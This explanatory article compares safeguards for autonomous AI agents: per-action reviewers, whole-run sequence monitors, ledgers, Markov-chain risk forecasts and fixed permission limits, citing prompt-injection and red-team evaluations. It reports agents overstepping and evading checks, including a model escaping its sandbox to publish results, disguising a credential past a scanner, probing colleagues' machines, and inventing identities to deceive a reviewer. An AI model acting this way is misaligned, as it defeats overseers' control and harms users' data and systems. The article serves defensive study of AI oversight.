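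Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection. The company prepared 72 scenarios with planted instructions and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested with auto mode on. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with all permission checks off, so the models resisted nearly all of them on their own and there was little left for auto mode to stop. Repeated runs of one scenario also provide less evidence than new scenarios would. Zero successes in 72 scenarios is still compatible with a success rate of about 4% on others of the same kind.

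Later that month, a researcher named Rehberger reported in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that his attacks on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs. He tried each variant only five times and doesn't claim a general success rate, but his result does show that Trajectory Labs' zero applies only to the attacks it tried.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

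The difference may come partly from the kind of work people do in each mode. Vorwerck quotes a Gusto engineer who switches from auto mode to checking each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If other users do the same, manual sessions include more work that could cause serious harm. The comparison is good evidence that manual approval doesn't prevent such harm, but weaker evidence that auto mode would have prevented more of it in the same sessions.

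### An independent test with 81% missed

In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026), Ji, Li and colleagues reported that auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions. They wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs and restarting services. Each request had one correct set of targets, alongside similar targets that the agent had to leave alone. They named the target in some requests and wrote only that something "could use attention" in others. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were unauthorised, and auto mode let 115 of them through.

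Part of the gap between 81% and 17% comes from actions the reviewer never saw. The agent carried out 93 of its actions by editing project files, which auto mode doesn't review, and 51 of those edits were unauthorised. The test environment kept the state of jobs and services in such files, so an edit could have the same effect as a command. Most edits in an ordinary software project are easy to undo, but leaving edits unreviewed is a weakness when the files control live systems.

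Among the 160 actions that did reach the reviewer, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The choice of cases explains much of the difference from Anthropic's results. Anthropic's 52 actions had looked wrong to somebody, while many of the unauthorised actions in this test differed from authorised ones only in a job number or an owner. Auto mode also hides tool results from the reviewer, so the reviewer had no list of jobs and owners to consult and often lacked the information to answer correctly.

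The pattern of misses fits that explanation. Auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target, compared with 77.6% when it covered a wide group. Ji and colleagues suggest that the reviewer reacts to the size of an operation and doesn't check whether the target is correct, but they add that the mix of tasks accounts for some of the trend. On high-impact systems, auto mode caught somewhat more unauthorised actions, but it also blocked 34.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 9.2% on low-impact systems.

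One type of task, clearing stored files, produced 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the miss rate is about 64%. A language model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Neither excluding that task nor allowing for labelling errors brings the miss rate near 17%, but Ji and colleagues say the two figures aren't comparable because they measured a deliberately difficult workload. They also tested the April 2026 version, before the changes that followed Apollo's attacks. The 17% depends just as much on its own workload, so a company whose staff give loose instructions about shared systems should expect auto mode to miss more than that.

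The reviewer also made little difference to the outcome of the test. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly modest difference on 682 coding tasks with hidden risks. Runs with auto mode ended in harm on 14.8% of the tasks, and runs without any approval on 19.7%. That comparison is imperfect because the researchers ran auto mode's reviewer on an OpenAI model and ran the unprotected agent in different software.

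### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex has a comparable feature that reviews fewer actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex runs commands inside its sandbox without review. When the agent tries to act outside the sandbox, such as by reaching a blocked website or editing a file elsewhere, a separate reviewing agent decides whether to allow it, in place of a person.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent took a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. "A reviewer on each action" is a loose description of both products, because each lets a large share of actions run without review on the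 assumption that they can't do much damage.

On synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The prompt injection tests covered running outside code, leaking secrets and uploading data. The refusal rate falls to 90.2% when they also include destructive deletions and tampering with data, although Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses weren't serious. OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI generated its cases while Anthropic collected them from real sessions. Neither company has published results on the other's cases.

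The figures for harmless actions aren't directly comparable either. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This counts the user's decision as correct, which is a weak standard if users approve nearly everything. The reviewer may have been right to refuse some of the remaining 0.9%.

Trajectory Labs tested auto mode and Auto-review against the same attacks. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded without Auto-review and 5.83% with it, a reduction of about two-thirds. Almost none succeeded against the model used with auto mode, even without the reviewer, so the test compares the underlying models more than the reviewers. Anthropic paid for the test and had the attacks optimised against one of its own older models. It notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

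Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the feature can fail. In their red-teaming, where people and programs deliberately attacked the system, the agent sometimes misled the reviewer into approving a command. They also warn that a model hiding its aims could write a harmless-looking request, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't monitor.

### What the reviewer should read

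Auto mode's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent could use them to talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action. It removes the results because they can contain planted instructions.

In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the reviewer worse at handling overeager actions, possibly because a longer transcript is harder to judge and contains more of the agent's own framing. The reviewer missed the least when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons.

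When the results are hidden, the reviewer can't check where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the name in a database or made it up. Many of the requests that Ji and colleagues wrote put the reviewer in this position. By contrast, OpenAI's reviewer also reads tool outputs and the messages that the agent shows the user, though not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up with read-only checks, but it rarely does.

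Wu and colleagues tested what kind of information helps a reviewer. The text of a command often doesn't show what the code it runs will do, as with the `python3 setup.py` prompt. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox without network access, records what the command changed and which secret files it read, and gives the reviewer a short report. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the earlier state.

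The test used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command.

| What the reviewer read | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full conversation and the report of effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

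More conversation made the reviewer more suspicious of every task, while the report let it tell dangerous tasks from harmless ones. The results were better still when the reviewer saw the command and the report but no conversation, at 1.0% harm and no false blocks. But these tasks hid the danger in code and left little doubt about what the user wanted. A reviewer needs the conversation when consent is in doubt. Wu and colleagues also built both the benchmark and Caper, and they didn't test attackers who adapt to Caper. A sandbox also can't show what would happen after the login at step 5 of the refund leak, because the second system is outside the sandbox.

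The evidence for hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer is therefore better than the evidence for hiding facts about the environment. A program can collect many of those facts without asking the agent or passing on whole web pages and files. Since March, Anthropic has begun giving the reviewer the state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work, and telling it whether the destination is public or private before the agent publishes code. In the refund case, the software could look up which account a credential belongs to and tell the reviewer before step 5.

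Reading the agent's private reasoning could also reveal a harmful plan before any single action looks wrong. Anthropic treats this as a separate check that complements auto mode. The action reviewer can still flag a model that hides its reasoning if its actions break a rule, and a second monitor can read the reasoning without exposing the reviewer to the agent's persuasive excuses. Apollo Research adds that every extra piece of text increases cost and delay, and is another place where instructions could be planted.

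### Blocking and offering another way

Auto mode and Auto-review both let the agent carry on after a refusal, which makes mistaken refusals less disruptive. According to Anthropic, a false positive usually leads to one retry, after which the agent finds another route. In OpenAI's internal use, the agent recovers from more than half of refusals without help from the user.

The refused actions in Anthropic's own examples often had an obvious safer version. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this, and the user decided what to do next. Another agent had to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control.

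Giving a specific reason for blocking an action helps the agent find a safer way to do the task. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to deploy a project with a tool that also overwrote a source file. Caper blocked the command and explained why, and the agent deployed the project by copying the files itself. With Caper, the agent finished 60.8% of the dangerous tasks safely. A rival system let each command run, then showed the agent what had changed and left it to undo any damage. With that system, the agent finished 22.5% of the tasks safely. In 36 of those 102 runs, the agent never undid anything, and 33 of the 36 ended in harm.

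Explaining a refusal also carries a risk, because it shows an agent still pursuing the same result what to change. OpenAI tells the agent not to pursue the blocked outcome through a workaround and to continue only with a "materially safer" alternative. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of the exact refused action, but the reviewer checks that retry too and may refuse it again.

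Apollo Research asks whether a reviewer should step in when the agent introduces something risky or only when it runs or publishes it. In the refund leak, blocking the search for credentials at step 4 would still let the agent finish the summary from the tickets and report the access error to the manager. But such searches are often routine, so a reviewer that always objected would usually be wrong. If the reviewer waits until the agent sends the archive at step 8, the case for blocking is much clearer, but by then the agent has logged in to the second system and copied 200,000 records.

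## The case for judging the whole sequence

A reviewer who checks actions one at a time can approve every step of a run that ends in a leak. Supporters of sequence monitoring argue that reviewing each action more carefully can't prevent this when the danger of an action depends on what the agent did earlier. Suppose an agent sends a file called `report.zip` to a company's auditor. In one run the file contains published product sheets, and in another it contains customer records that the agent copied three steps before. The command is the same in both runs, so a reviewer who sees only the command and not the earlier steps has to give the same answer both times and will be wrong once.

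Some reviewers of single actions see that history. Auto mode's reviewer reads the agent's earlier tool calls, but it uses them to decide whether one proposed action may run. A sequence monitor judges the whole run by comparing the combined effect of its steps with what the user authorised. In the refund leak, it could stop the agent after step 7, because summarising complaints doesn't require an archive of 200,000 customer records.

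### Why step-level error rates mislead

Defenders of action-by-action review can reply that blocking one action is enough to stop the chain. If a reviewer misses 17% of overeager actions, as auto mode did in March, and a leak requires three such actions, the chance of missing all three seems to be 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.17, or about 0.5%.

That multiplication is valid only if the misses are independent, meaning that a reviewer who misses one step is no more likely to miss the next. Steps in the same run often seem legitimate for the same reason. If the reviewer mistakes the manager's remark about one customer for permission to read the whole table, it may well accept the same remark as permission to export it. In the extreme case, where the reviewer misses either all three steps or none, the leak gets through 17% of the time.

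Even a small group of well-disguised runs can make the reviewer much more likely to miss every step in a run. Suppose the reviewer misses 90% of the steps in one run out of ten, and about 9% of the steps in the other nine. Its overall miss rate is still 17%, but all three steps now get through in 7.4% of runs, 15 times as often as they would if the misses were independent.

Multiplying per-turn miss rates can greatly overestimate how many attacks a detector stops. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, generated 12,000 simulated interactions, in which each attack took two to four turns. A detector that read only the current turn flagged 15% of the turns that belonged to attacks. If its misses had been independent, it would have stopped between 28% and 48% of the attacks, depending on their length, but it stopped only 15%.

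A simple keyword filter in the same test flagged 25% of the turns and stopped 68% of the attacks, which is about the rate expected for the longest attacks if each turn were flagged independently. The error from assuming independence therefore depends on the detector as well as the attack. Yu and colleagues designed their attacks so that no single turn would reveal them, so the experiment doesn't show how common such attacks are.

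If a sequence monitor uses the same model and reads the same transcript as the action reviewer, both may accept the same false permission. The monitor helps most when it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the reviewer, for example because it can see where the data came from.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI added a sequence monitor after problems with a model built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) reports that the model, which had been released internally on a limited basis, often kept trying when it met a restriction. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

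In one incident, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results to a code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the results.

In another incident, the model was trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected a credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential. It said openly, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the check. A monitor reading the whole run would have had plenty of evidence. The incident also shows why misses may not be independent, since an agent that has learned what a check reacts to can disguise every later step in the same way.

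OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. Finally, it added a monitor that watches the whole run for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and can let it continue if the alarm was false.

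To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a "small set" of the environments where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. In one miss, the model found that a resource was missing and began exploring and logging in to other machines assigned to its owner. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. OpenAI found no good reason for any of this. In another miss, the model tried to stop every process it could on a machine, but the command timed out.

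The low rating makes sense if it refers to the damage done. The first miss is more worrying as a test of the monitor, because unexplained movement between machines closely resembles step 5 of the refund leak, and a sequence monitor should detect it.

OpenAI published neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate. It notes that a replayed run may not repeat the original misbehaviour, so an uneventful replay doesn't necessarily show that the safeguards worked. By 20 July, several weeks after restoring access, the company had seen no serious circumvention. But it had both retrained the model and added the monitor, and it doesn't separate their effects. It describes the first version of the safeguards as deliberately conservative and says it has been tuning them to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so false alarms were probably a problem.

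The design also relies on the user's judgement. Pauses should be rarer than permission prompts, and the user can inspect the steps that led to each one, so a careful decision is more likely. But, as with approval prompts, a user who is misusing the agent can tell it to continue.

### Matching known attack sequences

One way to build such a monitor is to list dangerous sequences and look for them in the agent's history. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a program that checks each action against 170 rules and compares the session's history with seven attack sequences modelled on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In the data theft sequence, the agent reads sensitive data, encodes it and sends it outside.

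The program searches the history for an action that fits the first step, then for a later one that fits the second, and so on. Other actions can come between the matching ones. Once enough steps have matched, the program raises an alert and gives the current action a higher risk rating. The alert can come before the sequence finishes, so the program can stop the data from leaving.

In the refund leak, this could work at step 8 if the patterns treat the customer table as sensitive and the archive as a form of encoding. But an agent that encrypts payroll data and sends it to the company's accountant would match the same sequence, because the order of the steps doesn't show whether the user asked for them. A theft by a method that isn't among the seven wouldn't match.

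Yang tested the program on 300 scenarios, such as an attempt to delete a system file, and it gave the right verdict in 95.0% of them. This figure doesn't measure sequence matching, because each scenario contained a single action and the test cleared the history between scenarios. When Yang switched off the sequence tracker, accuracy stayed at 95.0% on these scenarios and at 95.4% on a second set of 630. The program took under two milliseconds per action, and the tracker accounted for most of that time. Yang acknowledges that the test did not cover sequences and plans one made of multi-step attacks.

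Yu and colleagues borrow a looser kind of matching from payment fraud detection. Their detector calculates 42 features of the interaction so far, such as how many of the last three turns used a high-risk tool, whether the recipient of an email is new, and the gap between a sensitive read and a later message to an outsider. A set of small decision trees turns these features into a risk score before the action runs.

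The detector flagged 66% of the attack turns, stopped 92% of the attacks, and took 4.6 milliseconds per check. The share of turns flagged is lower partly because every turn of an attack counts as dangerous, even an innocent-looking opening, while one timely flag is enough to stop the attack. A language-model detector that read the last three turns stopped 77% of the attacks and took about 43 milliseconds per check. In a separate comparison, removing the 11 features that describe how the interaction develops lowered the share of attacks stopped from 94% to 76%.

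This is better evidence than Yang's test that remembering earlier steps helps, because the attacks unfold over several turns. However, Yu and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the features, and some features fit the attacks closely. In one of the four attack types, the agent reads a sensitive file and then emails it to an outsider, which is exactly what the gap feature measures. An attacker who knows about that feature could use a different method.

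### Keeping a running ledger

A monitor can also keep a running record of what the agent may do and what it has touched. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that documents and tool results can inform an agent but can't authorise it to act. Its guard records who granted each authority, which targets and kinds of action it covers, and when it expires. Later steps can narrow that authority but can't widen it.

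For each proposed action, the guard works out the target, the likely effect and the source that prompted the agent to propose it. It then adds an entry to the ledger with the authority in force, how trusted the source and target are, the risk, its decision and what happened. The guard becomes stricter when the entries form a pattern, such as reading a secret and then sending something over the network. Blocked attempts stay in the ledger, so an agent that keeps trying other routes leaves a record.

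Qin and colleagues tested the guard on AgentTrap, a set of 91 attacks and 50 ordinary tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 36.3% to 5.5%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 88% to 84%. On DTAP-150, which covers work in fields such as finance and law, attack success fell from 7% to 1%, but completion of ordinary tasks dropped much more than on AgentTrap, from 90% to 72%.

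These results are for the whole guard, and the researchers didn't test it without the ledger. In at least three of the four attacks they describe in detail, the guard stepped in because a single action, such as running a script or reading an entire workspace, went beyond the agent's authority. It didn't need to detect a pattern across steps. The tests are therefore good evidence for checking authority before each action, but they don't show how much the memory of earlier steps contributed.

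In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) tested a running score more directly, though on chats rather than agents that use tools. Their system measures how far a conversation has moved from its starting point, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed, and whether the model is refusing less often. They generated 1,200 conversations of eight turns each. Half were harmful, and half were harmless conversations on similar topics.

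A small neural network combined these three signals with a few others, such as reply length, and reached an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. A simple weighted sum of the three signals reached only 0.598, so the result depends heavily on what the network learned from its training examples.

The network learned little about harm in general. Mishra and colleagues removed one of the three attack types at a time from the training data and tested the network on the missing type. The AUROC was 1.000 for attacks that wear down the model's refusals, 0.447 for attacks that split a forbidden request into harmless pieces, and 0.000 for attacks that gather facts about a person. In that last case, every harmless conversation scored higher than every harmful one. The harmless conversations were about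 famous historical figures and contained more names and places, which the ledger counted as disclosures.

The researchers then trained the network on a larger set, with reworded conversations and two more types of attack, and tested it on attacks written by people. It still ranked most harmful conversations above harmless ones (AUROC 0.919), but with the alarm level chosen on the synthetic data, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks.

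A general language model that read the whole transcript separated the original synthetic conversations perfectly. For an eight-turn chat, reading everything is a simple alternative to a ledger and takes little compute, but it takes a lot when an agent works for hours.

### Predicting a violation with a Markov chain

A monitor can also estimate where a run is heading. *SafetyDrift* does this with an absorbing Markov chain, a model that moves between a few states with fixed probabilities until it reaches a state it can't leave. The next state depends only on the current one.

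A small invented example shows how the calculation works. An agent is either "safe" or "elevated", and "violation" is the state it can't leave. From safe, 10% of steps lead to elevated and the rest stay safe. From elevated, 20% lead to violation, 10% go back to safe and 70% stay elevated. Let $t_S$ and $t_E$ be the expected number of steps to violation from safe and from elevated. Each is one step plus the expected time from wherever that step leads:

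$$t_S = 1 + 0.9\,t_S + 0.1\,t_E$$

$$t_E = 1 + 0.1\,t_S + 0.7\,t_E$$

The first equation gives $t_S = 10 + t_E$. Substituting this into the second gives $t_E = 10$, so $t_S = 20$. An agent that starts out safe takes 20 steps on average to reach a violation, and one that is already elevated takes 10.

Most runs are short, so a monitor usually needs a shorter forecast. Over five steps, the same probabilities give a 13% chance of violation for an agent that starts in the safe state and a 57% chance for one that starts in the elevated state. If the company pauses any agent whose five-step risk exceeds 50%, the monitor will pause this one as soon as it becomes elevated, before it has broken any rule.

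*SafetyDrift* uses five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. Fixed rules set the level from the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its action can be undone. In the refund leak, reading the customer table would probably raise the level to mild, and finding a credential would probably raise it to elevated. Using that credential over the network would raise the level to critical, and sending the archive out would raise it to violated.

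The paper reports that every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised. This result is largely built into the model, because violation is the only state an agent can't leave and it can be reached from every other state. Any chain with finitely many states and these two properties will eventually reach violation with probability 1, however unlikely each step on the way is. The paper attributes the result to the rule that data exposure and tool use can never fall, but the small example allows a return from elevated to safe and still ends in violation every time.

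The chain has no state for finishing the task. Suppose 10% of steps from safe end the task in the small example, so that 80% stay safe instead of 90%. The chance of ever reaching violation then falls from 100% to 40% for an agent that starts safe, and to 80% for one that is already elevated. *SafetyDrift* similarly says that agents normally finish and stop, and that the risk within the expected length of the task is what matters in practice.

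In their own data, that risk depends a lot on the task. They ran Claude Sonnet several times on each of 40 simulated tasks and collected 357 runs.

| Kind of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

In communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% at every level. The monitor therefore uses a separate chain for each kind of task. On 72 test runs, it caught 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and flagged 11.8% of the harmless runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and flagged 38.2% of the harmless runs.

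The table suggests that task type alone could explain these results. Without looking at any actions, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, and nothing else, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and flag 20 of the 171 harmless runs (11.7%). The monitor performed almost identically, and its test runs had the same mix of tasks and violations as the full set. The published figures therefore don't show that following the agent's steps adds anything to knowing what kind of task it has.

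The labels may also explain why the violation rate is so high. They come mostly from the tool and file involved, regardless of what a message contains. An agent that reads customer data and emails a properly anonymised summary, as the user asked, can count as a violator. If a language model correctly approved that email, the test would record a miss. The authors acknowledge that the labels may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks. A fairer test would label the contents of messages and compare harmful and harmless runs of the same task.

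### Long records, split sessions and divided work

A monitor that rereads the whole run after every step processes the early steps many times. If each of 300 calls adds 500 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), reading the run once at the end covers 150,000 tokens, while rereading it after every call covers about 22.6 million.

In *AgentTrust*, Yang reduces the amount of text to process by sending the language model that judges unclear actions only the new text and a summary of the previous verdict. In simulated sessions of 50 turns, this cut the total from about 750,000 tokens to 96,000. The simulation estimated text volumes without running a model, so it didn't test whether the verdicts would be equally good. The model has instructions not to analyse the earlier part again, so if it misjudged an early step, it might miss the later action that should have exposed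 the mistake.

A ledger doesn't have to store the whole text, but it can still become slow. In Mishra and colleagues' system, calculating the signals took 73 milliseconds per turn in conversations of eight turns and 1,743 milliseconds in conversations of 128. They suggest keeping only the most sensitive entries in long sessions and letting old ones fade, but an attacker could then wait for entries to fade. In *SafetyDrift*, the record of data exposure never fades, which avoids this problem but means that an agent that opened one password file in the morning will still look risky in the afternoon.

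More history doesn't always improve a language model's judgement either. When the step-by-step judge in *SafetyDrift* also saw the three most recent actions, it caught 57.9% of violations instead of 52.6%, but it flagged 47.1% of harmless runs instead of 38.2%. The doubtful labels affect this comparison too, but it suggests that a monitor needs instructions on what to look for in the history.

A monitor can also lose the beginning of the sequence. *AgentTrust* keeps a separate history for each session, so if the refund agent finds the credential on Monday and uses it in a new session on Tuesday, the tracker starts Tuesday with an empty record. Attackers can deliberately split an operation into innocent-looking tasks, as they did in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. A company could link the sessions by user account or credential, but it would then have to keep the records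 for longer and might combine the work of several people who share an account.

Dividing the work among agents causes a similar problem within a single session. Suppose one agent reads the customer table and passes an extract to a second agent, which emails it outside the company. Under the rules in *SafetyDrift*, the first agent would be at the mild level, because it has read sensitive data but hasn't used the network. The second could still count as safe if the monitor has no record of what the extract contains. Together they have leaked the data, but neither reaches the violation level. The monitor could prevent this by passing the first agent's exposure level to every agent that receives its output, but only if the company logs every handover, including files that one agent leaves for another to find.

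## The case for limits fixed in advance

A limit fixed in advance works even when nobody notices that a run has gone wrong. If the refund agent's account can read only the ticket table, the query of the customer table at step 3 fails, regardless of how the agent interprets the request or whether a planted instruction prompted it. Supporters of fixed limits think the most reliable review happens before the run, when somebody decides which credentials, destinations and volumes to allow the agent.

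An agent can mislead the reviewer who checks its actions during a run. According to SC Media's *The API was built for applications*, a commentary on agents in finance, Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in 122 evaluation runs of agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. Deceiving a reviewer doesn't get an agent into a database that rejects its login.

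The limit has to be in the system the agent contacts. The same commentary describes a man in Melbourne who asked his agent to book a gym class. The gym allowed bookings only a certain time ahead, but the agent found that the booking system accepted earlier ones. When he later asked it to move him up a waiting list, the agent cancelled the place of the person ahead of him, which it could do because the system didn't check who was cancelling. The agent couldn't undo the cancellation.

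### Authority for one task

The quickest way to get an agent working is to give it a powerful account, such as a shared administrator login. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test agent that was meant to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The agent then tried to grant the access itself instead of filing a request.

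The article recommends giving the agent authority for a single act. In its example, an employee, Emily, asks for permission to view a customer's usage dashboard. The software takes her identity from her login, finds the dashboard in a catalogue of what she may see, and shows her exactly what it will submit. When she confirms, it records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the permitted action, which is to submit one request for viewing access. This authority expires if the agent doesn't use it. Repeating the request doesn't create a second one, and a different dashboard needs a new confirmation.

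Finance departments apply the same idea to payments. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* reports that they tie each approval to the exact amount, recipient and account, so the agent can't change the payment afterwards.

In July, Microsoft (2026) recommended that each agent have its own identity, with a named owner and a stated purpose, and roles that cover only the resources it needs. The time limit should usually apply to the role, the access token or the approval. The agent can then keep the same name in the logs when its authority expires or is renewed.

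For the refund summary, the company could issue a token that lets the agent read only last quarter's tickets and expires after one hour. That would stop step 3 but not step 5, where the agent uses somebody else's credential. Step 5 would fail if that credential had already expired, so the company would also need to give short-lived credentials to its ordinary programs.

The operating system can also keep the agent away from files that store credentials. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) describes Microsoft Execution Containers, which run an agent's code in a separate environment with restricted access to files and the network. With these containers, an agent can edit a website's code but can't open the user's personal documents, according to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, and it can't change its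 own permissions.

### Destinations, caps and flat refusals

A list of permitted destinations would stop the transfer at step 8, because the outside address wouldn't be on it. A list of forbidden destinations is much weaker, since a thief can set up a new address in minutes.

Even a list of permitted destinations can be too coarse. A code-sharing site may host a company's private projects and other people's public ones under the same web address, so permission to contact the site covers both. To separate them, the limit has to name the project or account.

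A cap restricts how much the agent can do with access it legitimately has. Suppose the database returns at most 5,000 records per query. The agent can still collect 200,000 records with 40 queries, so the cap has to apply to the total for the task. A speed limit alone delays the agent, which gives someone time to step in, but at 1,000 records a minute it would still have all 200,000 in 3 hours and 20 minutes. The company has to set the cap high enough for the agent to do its legitimate work.

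Some permissions are too broad for any agent to hold. According to its documentation for agent identities, Microsoft blocks permissions that reach across a whole organisation, such as full control of all user accounts. Microsoft notes that even an administrator can't give an agent one especially sweeping permission. An agent can still get access to one person's mailbox if that person or an administrator consents.

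Auto mode's "hard denies" have a similar purpose, and Anthropic lets organisations add their own rules to them. But a model applies these rules, and it could fail to recognise a well-disguised attempt to send secrets outside. With Microsoft's block, the agent never holds the permission, so the block works even if the attempt goes unrecognised.

### Policies for tool calls

Progent, a system that Shi, He and colleagues published in 2025, limits an agent's tool calls with a policy that states which tools the agent may call and which values it may give them. For example, a policy might let a banking agent send payments only to recipients on a fixed list. An ordinary program checks each call against the policy before the call runs, so the decision doesn't depend on a model's judgement at that moment.

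The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks in which some tool results contain planted instructions. The first version of their paper reports that the share of successful attacks fell from 41.2% to 2.2%. A later version reports 0%, with agents completing ordinary tasks about as well as before.

These are strong results, but the test suits this kind of defence. AgentDojo has a fixed set of tools and tasks, so whoever writes the policies can know in advance what the agent will need. It also tests whether agents follow planted instructions, rather than whether they overstep while trying to help. A policy that allows payments to a landlord without limiting the amount would let an agent that misreads the bill pay him ten times the rent.

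Progent can also use a language model to write the policy from the user's request and update it during the run. This saves work, and the program still enforces the policy strictly, but the policy now depends on the model's interpretation of what the task requires. If the model treats "look into the refund complaints" as a reason to open the customer table, the program will allow step 3.

### A rule about order and time

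Some limits depend on what the agent did earlier. A company might adopt this rule: no export after reading customer data unless an approval for this export was given in the last ten minutes. In the notation of temporal logic, which describes the order and timing of events, the rule is

$$\text{export}(x) \land \mathbf{O}\,\text{read} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{O}_{\le 10\,\text{min}}\,\text{approved}(x)$$

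Here $x$ is the export of a particular file to a particular recipient. $\mathbf{O}$ means "at some point up to now", and its subscript limits how far back the monitor looks.

A runtime monitor is a program that checks such a rule while the agent works. It holds each export and allows it only if the rule is true at that moment. Suppose the manager wants the agent to send a file of complaints to the company's auditor.

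| Time | Event | What the monitor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent reads the customer table | Not an export, but the monitor records the read | Runs |
| 14:05 | The agent tries to send the file to the auditor | No approval for this export | Refused as missing |
| 14:07 | The manager approves this export | The monitor records the file, recipient and time | |
| 14:12 | The agent tries again | Approval is 5 minutes old | Runs |
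| 14:20 | The agent tries to send the file a second time | Approval is 13 minutes old | Refused as stale |
| 14:21 | The agent tries to send an archive to an outside address | No approval for this export | Refused as missing |

The monitor has to record only whether the agent has read customer data and when the manager last approved each export, so it doesn't need to reread the run. It gives a yes-or-no answer that anyone can check by hand, unlike a ledger that scores risk.

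The rule also has two gaps, which the company can close but could easily overlook. The agent could send the same file three times before 14:17, because the rule doesn't limit an approval to one use. It could also change the file after the approval and still send it, unless the monitor identifies the file by its contents rather than its name.

### Testing a runtime monitor

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, October 2026) tested a rule of this kind on an agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent may apply a repair only if an approval came within the previous six steps and a checkpoint (a saved state to return to) within the previous three. The monitor blocked the repair both when the approval was missing and when it was seven steps old.

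The clock in this test counts steps, each an attempted tool call or a successful completion, rather than minutes. An approval is still fresh after the agent pauses overnight, but it can go stale within a second if the agent makes a burst of quick calls. The ten-minute rule would need a monitor that reads timestamps.

Ferrando paired this monitor with a second one that checks where a report is going and what it contains. He tested them on seven scripted sequences with 34 tool decisions, six of which were unsafe. Without monitors, all six unsafe actions ran. With either monitor alone, two ran, and with both, none did. The monitors didn't block any of the 28 safe actions.

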